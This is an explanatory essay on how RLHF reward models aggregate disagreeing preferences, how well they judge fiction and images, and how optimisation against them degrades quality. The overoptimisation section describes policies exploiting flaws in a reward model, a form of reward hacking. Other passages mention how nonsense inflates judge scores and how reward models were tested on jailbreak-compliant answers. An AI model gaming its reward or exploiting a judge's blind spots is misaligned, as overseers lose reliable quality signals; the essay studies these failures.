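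Whether C also gives readers the most value on average depends on how much they like their second choice. Suppose a first choice is worth 1 to a reader, a last choice 0 and a second choice v. Always writing C gives an average of 0.2 + 0.8v, and always writing A gives 0.4 + 0.1v. C is better when v is above 2/7, or about 0.29, so it serves readers well if they like their second choice nearly as much as their first. If they like it only slightly more than their last choice, say with v at 0.1, the averages are 0.28 for C and 0.41 for A. Readers would rank the texts the same way in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the comparisons which case holds.

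Fairness is another reason to choose C. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will choose the first. They also report the classic objection that rules rewarding broad acceptability favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject. This objection is especially strong in art, where many people value a work partly because it wasn't made to please everyone.

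Replacing the reward model with another way of combining the votes would not change this outcome. Nash learning from human feedback uses no single score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. In the example, that policy would write only C, because C beats both A and B. Writing A and B at random in equal shares would not help either, because it gives readers the same average as always writing A.

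The strongest argument against C is that a writing system, unlike the committee, does not have to give everyone the same text. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half the users value only one response and the other half value only a second. Any fixed mixture of the two responses achieves half of the possible benefit, while a system that can tell the groups apart achieves all of it. The same would be true of the plain and lyrical camps if the developer could tell who belonged to which.

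### The voting rule inside the reward model

C's victory is an instance of a general result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, mood or criterion. They prove that a reward model fitted to such verdicts with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks works by their Borda count, the average probability that a judge prefers a work to another in the set. C averages 60% against its two rivals, while A and B average 45% each.

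Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a work with a higher average win rate in the data also gets a higher score. When the fit is as good as possible, the model's predicted average win rate for each work equals the work's average in the data, and raising a work's score always raises its predicted average. The proof works whether or not the judges share a standard. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, produces the same ranking in this idealised setting.

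A work's Borda count can also be calculated by finding the share of the other works that each judge ranks below it, then averaging these shares over all judges. The count ignores how strongly judges feel, so a judge's top-ranked work gets the same share from her whether she loves it or only slightly prefers it to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though the students who need the money lose far more than the majority gains in convenience.

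*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example of a similar case. Nine in ten people slightly prefer response 2, which they value at 1, to response 1, which they value at 0.5. The tenth person also values response 1 at 0.5 but finds response 2 offensive and values it at −10. Response 2 is worse on average (−0.1 against 0.5), but its Borda count is higher (0.53 against 0.47).

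Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A reader who claims to hate a story because of one adverb should perhaps not outweigh ten people who like it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when hidden context only adds random noise that follows the same pattern for every work, apart from some unusual kinds of noise. Careless judging might come close to this, but a difference in standards does not, because Martin's standard raises the ornate story and lowers the spare one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

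Their experiment with real data used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which had asked judges to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers in one half and the more harmless in the other. The researchers tested reward models on pairs in which one answer was safe and the other complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained on the helpfulness verdicts scored the unsafe answer higher 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness verdicts did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time, an intermediate standard that neither group of judges had been asked to apply.

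Judges who know the rule may also vote tactically. If both camps in the A-B-C example falsely ranked C last, C's average would fall from 60% to 20%, and A and B would tie for first place. If only one camp did this, the other camp's text would win. Paid raters have little reason to vote tactically, but users who rate a writing tool they rely on might do so.

### When the comparison texts decide the winner

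A Borda count averages over opponents, so it can change when the opponents do. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the spare story about the widower to the ornate one. If a developer collects verdicts only on this pair, the spare story's reward is higher by 0.405. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the policy writes the spare story 98% of the time.

Now the developer adds a clumsy imitation of the ornate story. All readers think it is worse than the original, but the 40% who dislike spareness would still choose the imitation over the spare story. If collectors show each of the three pairs equally often, the results are as follows.

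| Story | Against spare | Against ornate | Against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ornate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted scores now put the ornate story about 0.31 ahead of the spare one, and the same training makes the policy write the ornate story about 95% of the time. No reader has changed their mind, and the story that caused the reversal is nobody's favourite. The spare story still beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option among the known weaknesses of the Borda rule.

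No set of three scores can match all of these percentages, so the fitted model fits common pairs better than rare ones. The scores therefore depend on how often collectors show each pair. By contrast, the scores for A, B and C could match every result, so showing some of those pairs more often would not have changed them.

Many developers collect several verdicts on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks works by how many pairwise contests they win. It would put the spare story back in first place. But the reward model would then receive the same label for a pair that split readers 60 to 40 as for one on which they all agreed.

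The opponents usually come from a language model, so its habits affect the vote. A model may write the same story many times with small changes of wording. Each near-copy counts as a separate opponent, so a work that beats them gains each time. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to such near-copies, and a remedy that gives less weight to works that closely resemble many others. The remedy requires measuring how similar two works are, which for stories is partly a matter of taste, since one critic may see two versions of the same story where another sees a decisive change of tone.

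All of these results describe an ideal reward model that can give each work any score. A real one uses the same parameters for every work and has to generalise from a sample of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can cause a worse failure in a simple class of reward models. Even when every judge prefers one response to another, the fitted model may rank them the other way round because it also has to fit other comparisons.

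### How much readers can lose

The A-B-C example shows that readers can lose something on average, but not how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could give users to the average value the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible. When training limits how far the policy may drift from the starting model, the comparison is with the best policy within that limit.

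Gölz and colleagues assume that each user values each response somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula. A number, here called s to keep it apart from the drift penalty β, sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

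even with an unlimited number of users. For large s this is about s/2. If a user would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, then s is ln(99), about 4.6, and the bound is about 2.34.

A cult book shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of readers value a strange novel at 1 and each of a shelf of conventional novels at 0. The other 81% value the strange novel at 0 and each conventional one at 0.1. With s at 4.6, the first group chooses the strange novel over a conventional one 99% of the time. The second group has only a weak preference, so it chooses the conventional novel 61% of the time. Overall, the strange novel wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and conventional novels also win half of their comparisons with each other. The win rates therefore don't distinguish the strange novel from the rest, even though its average value is 0.19 and theirs is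 0.08.

Oddly, the formula's guaranteed share of the possible value falls as s grows, even though people's choices then follow their preferences more faithfully. People who waver when they care little reveal something about how strong their preferences are, and their choices reveal less of this at higher s.

Nash learning achieves the best possible bound. For standard RLHF without a limit on drift, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion can reach about s when s is large, but cannot grow faster than the square of s. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later showed that the Borda rule's distortion is at most twice the best possible bound. With s at 4.6, the Borda rule therefore guarantees users at least 21% of the achievable average, compared with 43% for Nash learning. Choosing whichever work most people rank first can do far worse when there are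 many candidates. This is a partial defense of the reward model's preference for C, since a rule based on first choices would have picked A or B.

Much of this reassurance disappears when training limits how far the policy can drift from the starting model, as it usually does. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, in which most users value c highly, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how each does against c. The minority's firm votes give b slightly more wins than a, although a is worth much more to users on average. If the starting model almost never writes c, the limit on drift prevents the policy from switching to c, so it must mostly choose between a and b, and it chooses b. The loss in such cases can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of selecting the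 pairs it has no upper limit.

The construction depends on judges comparing mostly works that the policy rarely writes. This gives some theoretical support to collecting pairs from the model being trained, a practice Lambert describes. But Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the starting model.

Distortion describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues tested this using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the results on ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed mixture for that group would have given its members 28% more. A method that could serve groups differently reduced this to 1.08. However, choosing among four coffees is simpler than choosing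 among the endless possible versions of a story, and the ratings showed how strongly people held their preferences, which a developer with only comparisons wouldn't know.

Averaging ratings this way also requires one reader's 0.8 to mean the same as another's. Someone who agrees with Hume that some critics judge better than others would not want a plain average.

### Reward models that score split cases as clear ones

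Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair that divides judges should at least get a smaller difference in scores than a pair on which they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether real reward models behave this way in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained individual judges' verdicts for two datasets of chatbot answers, where previously only the combined verdicts had been released. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judges each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair diverging if judges disagreed about which answer was better, unless the judges reported only ties or slight preferences. This definition covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

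Three of the researchers then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair. The most common cause was length, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Aesthetic taste contributed to 14% and 22%, respectively. One of those pairs answered a request for a refried-bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, so some of the disagreement probably came from judges missing mistakes.

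The team trained reward models on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, using either the majority verdicts or all the individual ones, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on majority data, predicted scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when judges had agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided, and 0.86 when most had called the pair a tie. The model therefore treated a sharp division more like a clear win than like a tie.

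Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference in scores identifies the pairs that sharply divided judges. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller difference than a randomly chosen pair on which judges agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. Every single-score reward model did worse, at 0.40 to 0.49, including two much larger models made by other teams. Training on all the individual verdicts did not help.

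This is consistent with the formula, because a reward model can give an unseen test pair the right difference only if it can detect from the text that readers will be divided. It may learn that judges often prefer detailed answers without learning when detail starts to annoy some of them. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of scores did better, at 0.58 to 0.65 in the versions they recommend, so the texts do contain some clues about when readers will disagree.

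A language-model judge showed the same weakness. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%, so it called ties somewhat more often when annotators diverged.

The study is limited as evidence about art because most of the requests were not for creative writing, and three to five verdicts per pair are too few to distinguish a lasting split from one careless judge. The models are also old. Later research supports the finding that disagreement is partly predictable, but it does not suggest that more capable models will predict it automatically. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) used the individual HelpSteer2 ratings to test a model that predicts a distribution of scores. Its predictions had more than one peak more often where people were more polarised. Disagreement also depended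 heavily on the question. In the judgments the paper analysed, all judges agreed about harmlessness in 87% of examples, while judges took opposite sides on overall preference in 46%.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested general language models on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Models trained to reason using automatically checkable rewards became significantly worse at predicting the spread of human answers when people disagreed widely. Prompting models trained with human feedback to reason step by step improved their predictions. Training on problems with one right answer may teach a model to look for a single answer even when readers have several, though the tasks did not include judging stories.

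## What reward models and language-model judges treat as good

Before training a system against a judge, developers usually test the judge on works with a known winner and count how often it picks that winner. Fiction has no correct answer to check against, as mathematics does, so somebody has to decide which story is better. The main tests leave that decision to different people, so the same accuracy means something different on each test. LitBench relies on Reddit users, WritingPreferenceBench on trained annotators, and StoryRMB on English students who mostly checked rankings they had not made.

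### Votes from a story forum

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post story ideas for others to write. The test has 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt, and the right answer is the story with more upvotes. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so they used only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser. They also removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one, and left out stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals were less than 25% apart.

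The best of ten general language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, while two small open models picked it 58% and 60% of the time. The team then trained reward models on another 43,827 pairs from the forum. A Bradley–Terry model and a language model trained to answer only with the letter of the better story both reached 78% accuracy. When the language model was trained to write out reasons first, accuracy was 72%.

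The general models may have been predicting Reddit upvotes. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and kept whichever worked best for each family of models. In three of the six, they asked which story would get more upvotes. Answering that question means making a prediction about a crowd, which Kant distinguished from judging beauty.

The forum's voters also have their own tastes. When the team read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. They also fitted a simple model to a few interpretable features, and it picked the winner in 61.2% of new pairs. Its largest positive weight was on a protagonist's inner thoughts, and its largest negative weight was on sustained first-person narration. A reward model fitted to these votes could learn a general rule against first-person narration, which few critics would defend.

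Some of the test's right answers are probably due to luck. Many losing stories have close to 10 upvotes, and a pair can enter the test with a result of 14 to 10. If two equally good stories each attracted 12 votes on average and the votes arrived at random, their totals would differ by four or more nearly half the time. Voters also don't have to read both stories, so the totals can't show whether people who read both would have agreed.

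To see whether the learned standard extends beyond Reddit, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The Bradley–Terry model ranked the stories, and 46 crowd workers compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked one. They chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin for the top and bottom of a large batch, but it isn't directly comparable with the 78% on the test, because it is a share of individual votes rather than of pairs. If every pair had split 56 to 44 in favour of the model's choice, the model would have matched the majority on every pair.

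### Scores from trained annotators

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, suspected that reward models mostly detect errors. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts from eight broad genres. They tried to match the texts in each pair for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious faults. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3.

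On this scale, original work that a magazine might publish earns a 3, competent but predictable writing earns a 2, and writing that follows a rigid template earns a 1. A well-made conventional story therefore can't earn the top score, although it is what many readers want from a detective story or a romance.

The table shows how often 21 models preferred the text that the annotators had scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

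| Judges | Average, both languages | Range in English |
|---|---|---|
| 4 scoring models | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| 14 prompted language models | 53.9% | 46.4–68.7% |
| 3 generative reward models | about 65% | 56.8–81.8% |

One scoring model, RM-Mistral-7B, judged 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs correctly. That is nearly nine standard errors above 50%, so the model had learned something about the annotators' standard, even though Ying and colleagues describe the scoring models' average as indistinguishable from chance. That average also includes two unrelated models with almost identical results in every English genre, which suggests a copying error.

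The 81.8% comes from a single generative reward model, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The paper concludes that judging creative quality may require written reasoning, but another model of the same size and type scored 56.8% in English. Among the prompted judges, those built to reason at length did no better than the rest, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 48.1%. These results, together with the drop from 78% to 72% in LitBench, make it unlikely that writing out reasons is enough to make a model a good judge of fiction.

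The winning and losing texts were also only loosely matched for length. In English, the lengths of the winning texts had a standard deviation of about 1,802, compared with 593 for the losing ones, so a judge could still partly predict the winner from length alone.

The paper's most striking finding is that a model's accuracy varies widely by genre. On Chinese poetry, for example, one scoring model was right 18.2% of the time and another 81.8%. Most of the percentages for this genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it had only 11 pairs. If so, the two models were right about two and nine pairs, and the difference is weak evidence of how either would judge poetry in general.

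### A human story among three machine stories

In StoryRMB, the test in *StoryAlign*, a judge picks the best of four stories with the same premise, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o, the best existing model, was right 66.3% of the time, and the paper's own StoryReward, trained to judge stories, reached 75.0%. GPT-4o's result is better than it looks beside LitBench's 73%, because choosing among four stories is harder than choosing between two. If the right story has the same lead over each of its three rivals under the Bradley–Terry formula, 66.3% on four-way choices corresponds to about 86% on two-way ones.

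The right answers came from several procedures. In 509 of the 1,133 sets, one story came from a person on r/WritingPrompts and three came from language models. The team assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators only to confirm it, which singled out that story. If the annotators also knew that a person had written it, they may have been more likely to confirm it, as the experiments by Haverals and Martin suggest.

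In the other 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories, and four more language models scored them. The scorers' rankings broadly agreed in 394 of these sets, and annotators checked the combined ranking. Annotators ranked the stories themselves in the remaining 230.

*StoryAlign* found that existing judges did worse on sets that included a human story, and concludes that they tend to favour machine writing. One prompted scoring method picked the right story in 94% of the machine-only sets but only 54% of the sets with a human story. This bias is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates it, because language models supplied the initial ranking for most of the machine-only sets. A language-model judge could do well on those sets simply by scoring stories as other models do.

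Several scoring models did worse on the whole test than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and one scored 14.9%. They must have consistently rewarded something that the right answers lack. A reward model fitted to experts' edits scored 24% on the same test. LitBench's reward model scored between 47% and 67% on five sets of pairs from research on expert editing, where guessing gives 50%. Training on one group's judgments did little to help either of these two reward models predict other judges' verdicts.

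StoryReward's training shows how easily a reward model can learn to recognise human writing instead of good writing. When the team first used human stories as winners and machine stories as losers, the model was right less than 30% of the time. They suspected that it had learned surface differences between the two. In the final version, some pairs contrasted two machine stories, one from a model that had seen how a human writer continued the story and one from a model that had not. StoryReward still tended to select stories with more extreme variation in sentence length than the correct choices. *StoryAlign* suggests that it may treat this feature of human prose as a sign of quality.

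### Where the disputed pairs went

The tests also differ in what they do with doubtful cases.

| Test | Right answer | Doubtful cases | Guessing | Best existing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Story with more upvotes | Dropped if totals were close | 50% | 73% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Text that most annotators scored higher | Dropped if scores were close | 50% | 81.8% (English) |
| StoryRMB, with a human story | Human story, if annotators confirmed it | Dropped | 25% | 66.3% (whole test) |
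| StoryRMB, machine stories only | Top-ranked story | Models' ranking kept if annotators could not decide | 25% | 66.3% (whole test) |

WritingPreferenceBench kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least one point apart. The majority requirement excludes very few pairs, because two of three annotators always agree when there are no ties. Most exclusions come from the required gap, which can remove pairs that annotators firmly disagree about as well as pairs they are indifferent about. Suppose two annotators score a spare story 3 and an ornate one 1, while a third does the reverse. The averages are 2.33 and 1.67, so if the rule refers to averages, it drops the pair even though all three annotators had a strong preference.

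Annotators for StoryRMB were unsure about 91 of the 600 human stories they checked, and the team dropped the sets containing those stories. But when annotators could not decide about a ranking of machine stories, the team kept the language models' order. Some of the test's right answers may therefore be based only on the language models' rankings.

Dropping doubtful pairs makes sense for testing whether a judge detects differences that most readers notice, but the resulting accuracy is a poor guide to how the judge will behave on the dropped pairs. In the MultiPref data, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs. If a judge matches the label on 80% of the clear pairs and does no better than chance on the others, its accuracy is 80% on a test that keeps only clear pairs but about 68% on all pairs (0.61 × 80% + 0.39 × 50%).

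Many training pairs will be close, and readers can split almost evenly on them. The seven readers who compared 60 pairs of machine stories agreed with each other only 53.9% of the time. If every pair divided readers in the same proportion, that would mean a 64 to 36 split. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would then match a particular reader 64% of the time. It could reach 73% or 78% accuracy on such pairs only by knowing something about the reader.

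### High marks for nonsense

Accuracy doesn't show which features of a text earn its score. Researchers can investigate this by changing a text and seeing how its score changes. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes such tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

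The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One extreme version that they rated highly includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, the models' assessment also changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

One explanation is that the models reward words that often appear in ambitious prose, whether or not the sentence makes sense. But "literary quality" is an open-ended criterion, and an experimental poet might defend the phrase. The results would be easier to interpret if Heilig had also asked the models whether each sentence was intelligible. His research has not been peer reviewed. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT began calling some of his phrases a literary experiment. He took this as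 a sign that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them, so later models may do better on his sentences without becoming better judges of literary quality.

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who took no part in the research, told AFP that nonsense can short-circuit a model's judgment, but that he wasn't sure people are very different. *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, supports his doubt. Students in the study rated grammatical sentences made of randomly chosen buzzwords as somewhat profound on average. They were judging profundity rather than literary quality, so only a test with Heilig's own sentences would show whether readers share the models' preference.

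If human raters who work quickly share this weakness, the models may have learned it from people, and replacing the models with such raters would not remove it. Shevlin pointed out that, either way, somebody can deliberately exploit the weakness where people rarely check an AI's work, as when an academic journal uses a language model to review submissions.

### Famous passages made worse

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took admired passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and wrote six damaged versions of each. For example, one version used plainer words, and another replaced the author's voice with neutral prose. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs. A second reasoning model, QwQ, scored them once.

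| Change to the passage | Average points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Average points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

DeepSeek R1's reasoning about good texts often praised precise vocabulary and word choice. But simplifying the vocabulary lowered a passage's score by less than half a point, while breaking up its sentences lowered it by nearly seven times as much. A policy trained against R1 would therefore probably gain more from elaborate sentences than from careful word choice, although a developer who read R1's reasoning would expect it to focus on word choice.

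The size of the difference is uncertain because Moëll's changes were not equally large. In the plainer version of the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "spiteful" becomes "mean", "venom" becomes "anger", and the last few words are cut. The neutral-voice version rewrites the whole passage. Human readers might also mind the full rewrite much more, but Moëll had no human scores to compare. Flattening the rhythm and simplifying the structure also overlap, since both break up sentences.

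The averages also don't show how much the effects differ between authors. Giving Woolf's passage a neutral voice lowered its score by 5.7 points, while the same change lowered Orwell's by only 0.4. Fitzgerald's score fell 6.2 points when Moëll simplified the passage's sentences. No fixed weight for voice or structure would describe how this judge scores all five authors. With only one passage per author, the differences may come from the passages rather than the writers.

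Fame may also affect the scores. In a related test, DeepSeek R1 scored 30 texts, from literary openings to anonymous forum posts, and named the author or work in its reasoning for six of them. It recognised four of the five literary openings and gave them an average of 9.5. The fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, received 8. A model that recognises *Beloved* may keep its score high when a few words change. Reputation can't explain everything, because a passage with all the changes lost more than five points. Moëll also wrote imitations of the five literary authors on new subjects, which averaged 7.8 against 9.3 for the originals. He admits the imitations were probably worse, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of fame.

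Vocabulary had little effect in Moëll's study and a large effect in Heilig's. But the studies tested different models, and Heilig added strange words to bare sentences, while Moëll replaced a few good words in prose that kept its structure. Both results are possible if a judge responds to general signs of literary ambition, because *Beloved* still shows many of them after "spiteful" becomes "mean", and Heilig's street scene had none until he added them.

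### How judges of pictures work

Developers of image generators commonly use two kinds of learned judge. An aesthetic predictor scores a picture on its own, while a preference model also takes the prompt into account. Many judges of both kinds build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors (long lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when a caption fits a picture.

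LAION, a German non-profit organisation that compiles open datasets, published a widely used aesthetic predictor in 2022. It takes the 768 numbers in a picture's CLIP vector and calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

LAION chose the weights w and the constant b so that the scores matched people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, as closely as possible. About 250,000 of the rated pictures were photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter contests and rate one another's work. The rest were mainly pictures from early image generators, along with some logos. LAION then scored a huge collection of pictures from the web, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used the high-scoring ones in training. The tastes of photographers who enter contests thus influenced an image generator before anyone had collected preference pairs from its users.

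Training a model on average ratings discards information about how much raters disagreed. A photograph that everyone rates 5 gets the same target as one that half the raters rate 2 and half rate 8. In *AVA* (2012), Naila Murray and colleagues compiled ratings from DPChallenge and observed that photographs with widely spread ratings were more likely to be edgy or open to interpretation, while those that people agreed about tended to be conventional.

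In *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), Jordan Taylor and colleagues applied LAION's predictor to about 330,000 images from two art datasets. The predictor gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, city scenes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. The researchers attribute this partly to the raters, who were mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of preference models. Xiaoshi Wu and colleagues (2023) built the first version using choices from a Discord server for Stable Diffusion, where users picked one of several pictures for each request. The data covered about 25,000 requests. The team adjusted CLIP to place the request's vector closer to the vector of the chosen picture than to those of the rejected ones. The score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between a picture's vector and the request's, so it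 rises as the two get closer.

For the second version, also from 2023, the team hired annotators, who made nearly 800,000 choices. *HPSv3* (2025) replaced CLIP with a larger model that processes pictures and text, and used more than a million comparisons. It also predicts a spread of scores for each picture, so it can represent uncertainty about a comparison. Over the series, paid workers judging pictures made for other people's requests replaced enthusiasts who had often requested the pictures themselves.

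### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

A preference model's score combines how well a picture fits the request with how attractive it looks. Suppose raters choose a polished picture over a rough one 80% of the time when both fit the request equally well. By the Bradley–Terry formula, polish is then worth ln(80/20), or about 1.39 points. Suppose fitting the request is worth 1 point. If a user asks for a blurred, badly lit photograph of an empty hospital ward, a polished photograph that ignores those instructions will score 0.39 points higher than a rough one that follows them, and the model will predict that raters prefer the polished one 60% of the time. A model could learn that polish counts against a picture in such cases, but only if its training data contain enough such requests.

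*Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), by Wenqi Marshall Guo and colleagues, tested how reward models and image generators handle requests for deliberately unattractive or unpleasant pictures, which an artist might want for expressive or critical purposes. Reward models gave such pictures lower scores even when they matched the request, and generators trained for aesthetic appeal often produced conventionally beautiful pictures instead. The researchers found the same bias when they edited existing pictures and when they had reward models score real abstract art.

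A low score for a real painting is hard to interpret, because the judge may be correctly predicting that most raters would choose something prettier. Scores for pictures made to order are better evidence of a fault. A user who asks for an ugly picture has stated part of the standard, and a judge that scores a beautiful one higher has failed to apply it. Developers can test for this by showing the judge the same two pictures and changing only the request. If the judge scores the polished photograph of the ward higher whether the user asks for an attractive picture or a disturbing one, its idea of beauty is overriding the request.

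## What happens when a system is trained hard against such a judge

A reward model that overrates polished photographs does limited harm while it only scores existing pictures. But training keeps changing the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores most highly, so an error that affects one picture in a thousand at the start can affect most of them by the end. The reward model's score can then keep rising while quality falls. Researchers have measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in some detail for text.

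### The rise and fall of the reference score

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring quality throughout training would have required too many human judgments, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests, always preferring the answer it scored higher, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the reference judge, whose scores were not used directly in the optimisation.

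Gao and colleagues optimised against the reward model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which has the language model write n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4.

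The reference judge's scores fitted two simple curves:

best-of-n: score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model scores zero, and the team fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means that losses overtake them sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

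Gao and colleagues interpret the constants as reflecting two kinds of error. Random error makes α smaller than the reward model's scores would suggest. If error and quality contribute equally to the variation in those scores, half of any apparent gain is illusory. Real quality still rises whenever the score does, however, so random error can't explain the fall. The team attributes the fall, and most of β, to outputs unlike those on which the reward model was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when readers find the answers too long.

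Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the reference score held up better. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, because at any given distance from that model the reference score was the same with or without the penalty. The team warns that this result may depend on their settings. Methods such as DPO, which skip the separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

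More verdicts help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much quality training can add, which grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that training allows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5, so the achievable gain rises by only about 12%. Training that allows much more divergence than the comparisons can support risks passing the peak. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

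### Judges that agreed on a test and differed in training

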